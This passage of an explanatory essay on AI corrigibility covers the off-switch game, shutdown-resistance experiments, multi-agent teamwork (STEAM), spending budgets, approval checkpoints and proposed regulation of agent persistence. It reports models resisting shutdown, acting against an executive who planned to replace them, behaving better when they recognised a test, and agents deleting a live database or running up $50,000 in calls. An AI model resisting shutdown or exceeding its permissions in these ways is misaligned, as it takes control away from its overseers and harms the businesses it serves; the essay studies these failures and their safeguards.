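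Thorstad describes a newer form of indifference, which Cullen and colleagues tested in 2026 in simple grid games where agents collect coins. They trained agents to have no preference between short and long games, but to collect as many coins as possible in a game of either length. Ordinary agents tend to press a button that makes the game longer, because they can then collect more. The indifferent agents choose at random between short and long games. Thorstad objects that agents choosing at random can miss out on an unlimited number of coins, since the long game may offer far more than the short one.

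Carey and Everitt point out that an obedient agent can still make itself indispensable, so that people no longer dare to stop it. For example, if the storage agent were halfway through moving a live database, it might obey an order to stop at once, but stopping would bring down the business. Their definition therefore requires that shutting the agent down never leave people worse off than a neutral baseline. It also requires the agent to ensure that its user will ask it to stop whenever stopping would be better. Carey and Everitt found in 2023 that no existing algorithm met all of Soares and colleagues' requirements.

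### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for conditions under which an agent would have its own reason to leave its off switch working. In their off-switch game, a robot can take an action at once, which bypasses the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but only the human knows how good the action is.

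Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. For the storage agent, it could be deleting a folder that probably contains rubbish but might contain evidence. If the human always judges correctly, the expected values are:

- acting at once: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to the human: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a rational human is never worse for a robot than its other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Deferring is worth more in that case because the human blocks the action only when it would do harm.

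If the agent is certain that the action is worth +10, both acting and deferring are worth 10, so it gains nothing by deferring. This makes a difference once the human can be wrong. Let e be the probability that the human makes the wrong choice, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth:

- to the uncertain agent: 0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.3 × e × (−20) = 7 − 13e
- to the certain agent: (1 − e) × 10 = 10 − 10e

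| Chance of human error | Uncertain agent: value of deferring (acting is worth 1) | Certain agent: value of deferring (acting is worth 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | 10 |
| 10% | 5.7 | 9 |
| 40% | 1.8 | 6 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 5 |

The uncertain agent does better by deferring as long as e is below 6/13, or about 46%. The certain agent does better by acting if there is any chance of error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a different version of the game. If the human sometimes errs, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty may not be enough.

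*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a more general formula, in which the human can misjudge good and bad actions at different rates. If a busy administrator approves every request without reading it, all actions go ahead, good and bad. Deferring is then worth 7 − 6 = 1, the same as acting at once, so the agent has no reason to ask.

Sometimes an agent should not obey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler alone to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. They also warn against making an agent as uncertain as possible, because it could no longer tell which actions are worth proposing. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had.

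The game also assigns no penalty for using the human's attention. If asking carries a penalty, the same rule applies as for other checks, and the uncertain agent should ask a perfect judge only if the penalty is less than the expected harm, which here is 0.3 × 20 = 6.

### When each side knows something different

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In one of their examples, an assistant has a piece of code that will delete some files for its user. The code suits either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of the user's operating system. Only the assistant knows which version the code suits, and only the user knows which version the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

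| Computer runs | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running code, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which gives an average result of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs code for 1.0 without asking, because a mismatch there does little harm, and asks only about code for 2.0. Under the best joint policy, the assistant therefore bypasses the user half the time, even though both want the same result and the user reasons perfectly.

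If the assistant could tell the user which code it has, the user would approve only the two matching combinations, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the assistant would do best to ask every time. Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is an optimal policy if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed. But they also show that allowing limited communication or giving the human more information can make the best policy less deferential. An agent that asks "May I delete this folder?" should therefore also say what it knows about the folder.

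### If the agent's model is wrong

Carey objects that the agent in the off-switch game defers only if it has a correct model of what the human might want. If a programming error reverses the sign of the possible loss in the earlier example, the agent believes that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and +20 with probability 0.3. It is still uncertain, but it expects a good result either way. It calculates that acting is worth 13 and deferring is worth 13 × (1 − e), so it prefers to act if there is any chance of human error. If the action is really worth −20 and the human tells it to stop, the agent treats the order as a mistake.

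Carey's own example also uses a sign error. The robot has a faulty model in 10% of cases, and in half of those the fault leads to a loss of 50. The average loss from this is 2.5, more than the robot can gain, so the human loses on average whatever orders they give. An off switch makes no difference if the robot decides whether to obey it. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey, the human can get an average of 0.9, but only if the robot can't avoid the situations in which the switch works. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that would work even if the rest of the system contained serious errors.

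An agent that overrules an order has concluded that the human has erred, and it makes the same calculation whether that conclusion is right or wrong. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether ignoring a shutdown command for this reason is a feature or a bug.

In a related objection, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's side argued that an uncertain agent has a better option than letting people switch it off. It can refuse, learn all it can about what they want, and then act on its own conclusions, which may be wrong. Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, replied in an exchange with Yudkowsky published in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022).

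Russell answered that an agent could become certain of something very wrong only if its designers had given the truth a probability of zero at the start. If they had left out the exact truth but included something very close to it, the agent would still serve people well. He added that continuing to observe might itself do harm, for example by using scarce resources, which would give the agent a reason to ask permission. Yudkowsky replied that the agent will stop asking once it expects no further useful evidence, even if it is not certain, and that it can foresee that point and protect itself in advance. In his view, any learning rule people now know how to write would end up far from what they value.

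Astral Codex Ten concludes that they disagree mainly about whether an agent could have a wrong model that no evidence would correct. Such an error seems quite possible in an ordinary subsystem. The storage company forgot to mention its records, and whoever designs the agent's model of the company's wishes could forget them too. Russell's reply holds only if the designers have allowed for such omissions.

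Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proposes a design that depends less on the agent's uncertainty. The agent has separate values for deferring to people, keeping its off switch available, telling the truth, limiting side effects and completing its task. The design ranks these values so that no amount of task reward can outweigh deference. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in the off-switch game and describes this as the first complete formal solution. Engineers would still have to build or train an agent that has these values in this order.

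### The shutdown experiments

Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, tested whether language models would let a shutdown interrupt their work. Partway through a series of maths problems, the models received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Chin reports that in the first trials, in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 when it did. Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini models almost always allowed the shutdown.

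A later version covered thirteen models. According to Thorstad, the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs without an instruction to comply. With such an instruction, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to comply even if this interfered with its task. Thorstad reports a rate of 2% when the instruction took priority over every other instruction. Chin instead reports about 90% for Grok 4 under strong instructions, so it is uncertain how Grok 4 responds to the clearest wording.

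Critics argued that the original instructions were ambiguous, because they set a task and announced a shutdown without stating which took priority. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, tested this by changing the prompts. According to Thorstad, resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions gave shutdown priority and explained how to comply. It also disappeared when the instructions gave a reason for the shutdown.

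Schlatter and colleagues responded that clearer wording had not eliminated resistance in every model they tested. They had not claimed that the models had a survival instinct, and both sides largely agree that the models were trying to finish their task. Chin reports that Palisade's researchers suspect training on maths and programming is partly responsible. However, models resisted more when they were told they would never run again, which is harder to explain only as an attempt to finish the task.

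Thorstad adds that the experiment used only one kind of task, in which continuing did no significant harm, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one model. He also distinguishes between announcing a shutdown and asking a model to allow it. The runs without an instruction to comply therefore show what models do by default. The runs with one are a better test of obedience, and most models complied much more often in them.

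These criticisms weaken the case that language models want to survive, but an agent can ignore an order to stop without any such desire. If the storage agent's instructions don't rank an order to stop above the task, it may put finishing first. The company can prevent some of these failures with one clear sentence that gives such orders priority, if it writes the sentence beforehand and the agent still has it when the order arrives.

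Later experiments have found resistance to shutdown in other settings. Chin describes a December 2025 test by Palisade in which a robot sometimes resisted, and instructions to allow shutdown reduced the resistance but did not end it. Fortune (2026) reports on a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they knew that other models were present. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying human behaviour or avoiding harm to other agents. A company that relies on one agent to switch off another should therefore test whether it will.

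Training can reduce such behaviour. In a separate Anthropic experiment that Chin describes, models from several developers took harmful action against a fictional executive who planned to shut them down. Anthropic later trained Claude on examples of safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI, which lowered the rate of this behaviour from 65% to 19%. More recent Claude models score at or near zero. But in the original experiment, Claude misbehaved much more often when it treated the situation as real in its written reasoning than when it treated it as a test. Low scores may therefore be partly due to models recognising the test.

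## Ways to make a subsystem check

An order to stop helps only if somebody notices that the task should end and sends the order in time. A company can also set up the task so that the agent checks for reasons to stop, hears about them from another agent, has permission that expires, or must answer a question before continuing.

### Stating the reason with the task

The company told the storage agent to free 100 GB by deleting old records. It could have added: "We are deleting these because nobody needs them any more. If you find that somebody does, stop and tell us." This is Levesque and colleagues' relative goal in ordinary words. Without the second sentence, the agent would be allowed to stop if the reason no longer held, but would not be required to.

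For this to work, the person who assigns the task has to know the reason for it, and the agent has to take that reason into account. A language such as CANPLAN2 guarantees the second part by testing the programmer's conditions after each step. The evidence that language models do so is indirect. Coding agents stayed within a permitted scope when researchers stated that scope, and models that had resisted a shutdown stopped resisting when the instructions gave a reason for the shutdown. Neither experiment tested what happens when a stated reason becomes false halfway through a task, as it does for the storage agent.

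The agent also needs evidence about the reason, and the method fails most often at this step. No program can check directly whether nobody needs a set of records, so the designer has to substitute something the agent can look up, such as whether a file appears in the legal department's register of holds. But someone may still need a file that isn't in the register, such as a tax inspector who has requested it or a manager who still uses it.

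The lookup may also return nothing because the register is offline or the agent's login has expired, so the instruction should require the agent to pause when it gets no answer. It should also require a new lookup immediately before each deletion, because an earlier answer may be out of date by then, as the slow program's check was at Amazon.

### Obliging whoever finds out to tell the others

Suppose the company has a second agent that reads court papers and enters legal holds in the register. This legal agent identifies the hold at once, but its task ends when it makes the entry, so it has no reason to notify the storage agent.

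Levesque and colleagues' 1990 theory of joint action would give it one. The central idea is the joint persistent goal, which a team holds towards a result p for a reason q. As Tambe, in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, sets it out, the team has such a goal if:

1. all the members mutually believe that p is not true now;
2. they mutually know that they all want p to become true;
3. until they mutually know that p is achieved, unachievable or irrelevant, they mutually believe that each of them holds p as a "weak goal".

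A belief is mutual if every member has it, believes that the others have it, and so on. The result p is irrelevant if q is false. A member with a weak goal either is still pursuing p in the ordinary way, or has privately discovered that p is achieved, unachievable or irrelevant and has committed itself to making the whole team believe this too. A member may therefore decide on its own to stop working towards p, but it may not leave without telling the others.

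If the two agents had formed a joint goal to delete the records because nobody needs them, the legal agent would have had to tell the storage agent about the hold. The storage agent would not have needed access to the lawyers' email. But the company would have had to think of the legal agent as part of the deletion team, which few people would do when assigning a storage task.

Tambe, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, adopted the theory after his own agents failed to share information with each other. The agents piloted simulated attack helicopters in a military training program. A company of up to eight helicopters would fly to a holding point, where most waited while one or two scouts went ahead to check the planned attack position. Each pilot had its own plan, with fixed instructions about what to report and when.

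In *Teamwork in Real-world, Dynamic Environments*, Tambe describes failures in a three-day exercise in October 1995, with up to 400 agents on the simulated battlefield. A scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report. A company commander recognised that the mission was complete and flew home alone, leaving the rest at the battle position. The pilot assigned to coordinate with the commander had been shot down, so the others were not told.

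The later paper lists nine such failures. In one, a company was planning a detour around an enemy vehicle when one of its pilots destroyed the vehicle. The pilot told nobody, so the company took the detour unnecessarily. In another, every helicopter ran out of ammunition, but the company did not conclude that its mission was over. Each pilot had information about its own ammunition, but no part of the system combined this information. The programmers could add a message to prevent each failure, but only after they had seen it happen.

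### How STEAM works

Tambe's remedy was STEAM, a set of about 300 general rules for teamwork that programmers can add to agents built for different jobs. The programmer marks some tasks as team tasks and lists the conditions that would make each one achieved, unachievable or irrelevant. An agent can end a team task only by changing the team's shared beliefs, so if it sees that one of these conditions is true, it first broadcasts the fact. In Tambe's example, a pilot sees a tank on the way home and sends a message that ends the current flight plan and gives the tank's position so the others can avoid it.

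A crashed scout can't broadcast, so STEAM also lets the programmer state how a team task depends on its members' roles. Waiting at the holding point makes sense only if somebody is scouting. When the scout crashes, the others infer that the task has become impossible and look for a member or subgroup to replace the scout. If they find none, they return to base instead of waiting.

Messages have a price, and in a battle a radio broadcast may give away the company's position. STEAM therefore weighs each one. Let B be the team's reward for ending a task properly, C the cost of a message, τ the probability that the others don't already have the information, and M the loss if they act without it. Sending the message is worth B − C to the team, and staying silent is worth B − τM on average. So the agent sends it if

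τM > C

Suppose sending a message does the company 1 unit of harm, and deleting records under a legal hold does 1,000. The legal agent should then send a message even if there is only a 1% chance that the storage agent has not heard about the hold, because the expected harm of staying silent is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, which is more than 1. These figures measure harms and benefits to the whole team, so if the designers supply the right ones, the agent no longer counts only its own share of the harm, as it did in the earlier calculation. Tambe's designers set the figures themselves, and STEAM used rough values of low, medium and high.

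Sometimes an agent can't tell whether an event really ends the task. STEAM then includes the probability δ that it does, and the cost N of a false alarm:

δτM > C + (1 − δ)N

Suppose the legal agent reads a letter in which a customer hints at a lawsuit. There is a 2% chance that the old records will be needed, the storage agent has certainly not heard, and stopping it needlessly carries a penalty of 50. The left side is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 and the right side is 1 + 0.98 × 50 = 50, so the legal agent should not tell it to stop. For such cases, STEAM has a weaker message that reports only a possible threat to the task. This helps less than a definite message but carries no penalty for a false alarm. The storage agent might respond by leaving that customer's records until last.

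### What STEAM achieved

To measure the value of this selectivity, Tambe compared three kinds of four-helicopter team under six sets of conditions, such as poor visibility or a higher communication cost. "Cautious" teams sent every message the theory called for. "Balanced" teams used the formulas. "Reckless" teams spoke only when the loss from silence would be high.

The cautious and balanced teams completed the mission in all six conditions, but the cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. With more than six helicopters, the cautious team's messages kept the simulation from running in real time. The reckless team failed. In normal conditions, it got stuck on the way to the battle position because no member sent a message that the formulas rated as only medium in importance. On a transport mission, a reckless team managed with one or two messages, but when Tambe made some helicopters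 arrive late, it went wrong while the balanced team coped.

STEAM dealt with all nine listed failures. Teams using it took part in about ten military exercises, and the human pilots who set their missions reviewed them favourably. A second helicopter team used the same rules and needed no new ones for coordination. This is good evidence that a general duty to tell others can replace a long list of special messages, although it comes from simulations and from the system's own designer.

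A simulated football team could use only 38% of the rules, because its players often failed to recognise what their opponents were doing or that a teammate had failed. The duty to tell others doesn't help when no member notices anything. STEAM also left disagreements to the team's leader, whose choice the others had to follow. Tambe noted that the problem of reaching mutual belief over an unreliable channel remained unsolved.

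Language models can exchange messages in ordinary language without such rules, but they may then lack a shared way to end the exchange. Galileo Research (2026), summarising *Agents of Chaos*, lists a case in which two agents looped in conversation for about an hour, and concludes that multi-agent systems need termination conditions. The verifier described earlier, which kept rejecting adequate answers, had a similar fault. If the two agents had shared a joint goal, either one would have been obliged to tell the other once it recognised that the conversation had served its purpose. This single case doesn't show how often such loops occur.

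### Expiry dates and budgets

If no agent or person notices that a goal has lapsed, the company can still limit how long the agent works and how much it uses. A case in Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), published by Google Cloud, shows the value of such a limit, and Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) gives the details. A global financial-services company had an agent that reconciled anomalies in its accounts and could read from and write to its billing databases directly. The agent came across a corrupted null, a marker for a missing value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. It repeatedly tried to force a correction. In under an hour, with no attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions.

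The company still wanted its accounts in order, so the agent's larger goal still applied, but correcting this one record was not worth $50,000. An agent with single-minded commitment would keep trying until it stopped believing that a correction was possible, and it might think each new attempt could work.

A budget would have ended the loop without any judgement about whether the next attempt might succeed. The calls cost a little over $3 each on average, and the agent made more than 250 a minute. At a steady rate, a $500 budget would have run out after about 150 calls, in well under a minute. A ten-minute deadline would have been much less effective, because the agent would have spent more than $8,000 in that time.

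Churchill, whose company runs its own agents, argues that the software must check the spending limit before each paid call and refuse any call that would exceed it. A spending report would have arrived after the money was spent. Knight Capital's $2 million limit did not help because it could not block orders. Churchill also recommends that an agent stop and ask for help when a tool fails in a way it can't resolve, and that it have no more authority than its job needs. If the accounting agent could only have proposed corrections for someone else to apply, it would have wasted some money but would not have changed the live transactions.

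A deadline limits damage in the same way, but it can't detect when the company no longer wants the agent's goal pursued. The storage agent in the earlier calculation had a goal that lapsed once every 50 hours on average, after which the agent did harm of 100 an hour. If its permission expires every five hours, a lapse can do harm of at most 500 before the agent stops. But the chance of a lapse within five hours is only about 10%, so about nine times out of ten, the expiry interrupts work that the company still wants. Somebody has to check after each expiry whether the goal has lapsed.

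A budget also has to limit whatever is at risk. A spending limit would not have protected the storage company's records, because deleting a file costs almost nothing. The PocketOS agent deleted a live database with one command, so only a limit of zero commands would have prevented it. The storage company could cap how much its agent deletes in a day and move the files to a holding area for 30 days before erasing them. The lawyers could then recover any file the agent had removed in the 30 days before they announced the legal hold. If an agent can start sub-agents, the limit has to apply to their combined total, since ten sub-agents with $500 each can spend $5,000.

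### Questions at checkpoints

When an agent's permission expires, the company can question the agent before renewing the permission. It could ask the storage agent what it intends to delete next, which document allows this, and how it has checked whether anyone needs the files. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, agents broke rules less often when a simulated user asked whether they were confident, and why, than when the user expressed trust in them. An agent may also have its own reason to ask before acting, but only if it is uncertain about what its user wants.

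Checkpoints need a person or program that will read the answers and act on them. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites a 93% approval rate for permission requests from Claude Code. Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that people approve without reading. If one request in a thousand were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. To find out whether people are reading, a company would need to plant some harmful requests and count how many are approved.

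In Anthropic's 2026 data, according to Resilient Cyber, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. Among users with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Anthropic describes this as a steady accumulation of trust, but cautions that some users may be changing a default that never suited them, since Claude Code initially requires approval for each action.

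Experienced users still supervise the agent, but they have moved from approving actions beforehand to watching and interrupting. jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises the study, reports that the interruption rate rose from 5% after about ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* explains that experienced users let the agent proceed and step in when something seems unusual.

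That may be a sensible way to supervise a programming agent, since a programmer can usually undo a bad edit. It would not have saved the PocketOS database, which was gone within nine seconds. It also requires somebody to watch, and a storage agent might work through the night.

Blockchain News reports that Anthropic's researchers oppose rules requiring human approval for every action because they expect such rules to add friction without improving safety. Anthropic sells the agent and has an interest in fewer interruptions. Its figures support the view that many people will turn off constant approval requests if they can. But figures on approvals and interruptions don't measure harm, so they can't show that the requests prevented no harm.

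### Does checking make an agent useless?

Using an agent that stops to ask at every step may be no quicker than doing the job by hand. The agent can instead check when something relevant changes. Tambe's balanced teams sent messages when something had happened that the others needed to know, and they completed the same missions as his cautious teams with a small fraction of the messages. In Tileworld, the agent that replanned early only when its target vanished beat agents that replanned more often.

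Checks triggered by relevant events can also be safer than constant ones if the reviewer has limited attention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the storage agent wants to delete 10,000 files, 20 of which somebody still needs. A person who has to review every file, at one minute each, grows careless and catches only half of the 20. If the agent asks only about files with a warning sign, such as a recent change or the name of a customer in a dispute, it might ask about 200. The person reads these carefully and recognises 95% of the needed files among them. Whether this saves more of the needed files than reviewing everything depends on how many of the 20 have a warning sign.

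| Files the agent asks about | Reviewer's time | Needed files saved, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 167 hours | 10 |
| 200, including 16 of the 20 needed | 3.3 hours | About 15 |
| 200, including 8 of the 20 needed | 3.3 hours | About 8 |

The triggered checks save more files in a fiftieth of the time when the warning signs are good, but they save fewer when the signs are poor, even though the reviewer does better work. They break even when the signs pick out about 53% of the needed files, since 0.53 × 0.95 is about 0.5.

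Triggers therefore have the same weakness as stated reasons, since both depend on somebody foreseeing what will matter. A company can test its warning signs by having a person also review a small random sample of the files that did not trigger a question. If the sample includes files that people need, the signs are missing too much. The company could require a check for every action that nobody can undo, since there are usually few of them.

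### Regulating persistence

A company that runs an agent may not bear all the harm the agent does. If the storage agent destroys evidence, the customer who is suing may lose the case, so the company has less reason to pay for checks than the customer would like. This is one argument for rules imposed from outside the company.

Boddy and Joseph proposed in 2025 that regulators measure and limit an agent's "agency". They divide it into goal persistence (discussed earlier with the blocked-route test), preference rigidity, and independent operation. Preference rigidity is how consistently the agent keeps the same preferences across tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking.

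They would take the measurements inside the language model. As a model works, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Researchers can train a "linear probe", a simple formula that uses these numbers to estimate some property, and Chen and colleagues did this in 2024 for a chatbot's internal estimate of its user's age, gender, education and social status. They could also change the estimate by altering the numbers. Boddy and Joseph propose to do the same for persistence:

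h ← h + αv

Here h is the list of numbers at one layer, v is a direction associated with persistence, and α is how far to push h along v. An operator would set a slider between −1 and 1, and the software would adjust α until a second probe's reading of persistence matched the slider. Boddy and Joseph argue that this would be harder to deceive than monitoring what an agent writes, since an agent might manipulate its output.

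Regulators could then require developers to test high-risk agents before release, and could set stricter limits for sensitive uses. Insurers could charge more to cover agents with high agency. For risks to society as a whole, Boddy and Joseph suggest a ceiling that no developer may exceed.

They have not built the sliders, and acknowledge that the approach needs testing on different kinds of agent. Persistence may not correspond to one direction in a model, and a probe trained on some tasks may be wrong on others. A regulator would also need access to the internals of commercial models.

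Even an accurate reading might measure the wrong thing. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, added persistence increased both rule-breaking and success on difficult problems, so limiting persistence in general could reduce violations but make agents stop too early again. Boddy and Joseph themselves suggest that agents in critical infrastructure might have low rigidity and independence but high persistence, for reliability. In a power station, high persistence would keep an agent working despite a faulty sensor, but it might also keep the agent working after the operators' needs had changed.

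A regulator could test whether an agent distinguishes obstacles it should work around from reasons to stop, without looking inside the model. It could give the agent pairs of tasks that are identical except that one is blocked by a broken tool, while the other is blocked by a rule or the reason for it no longer applies. The agent should find another route in the first and stop in the second. An agent that treats both the same way is either unreliable because it always gives up or dangerous because it always continues, but a single score for persistence could not identify an agent that responds correctly to each.
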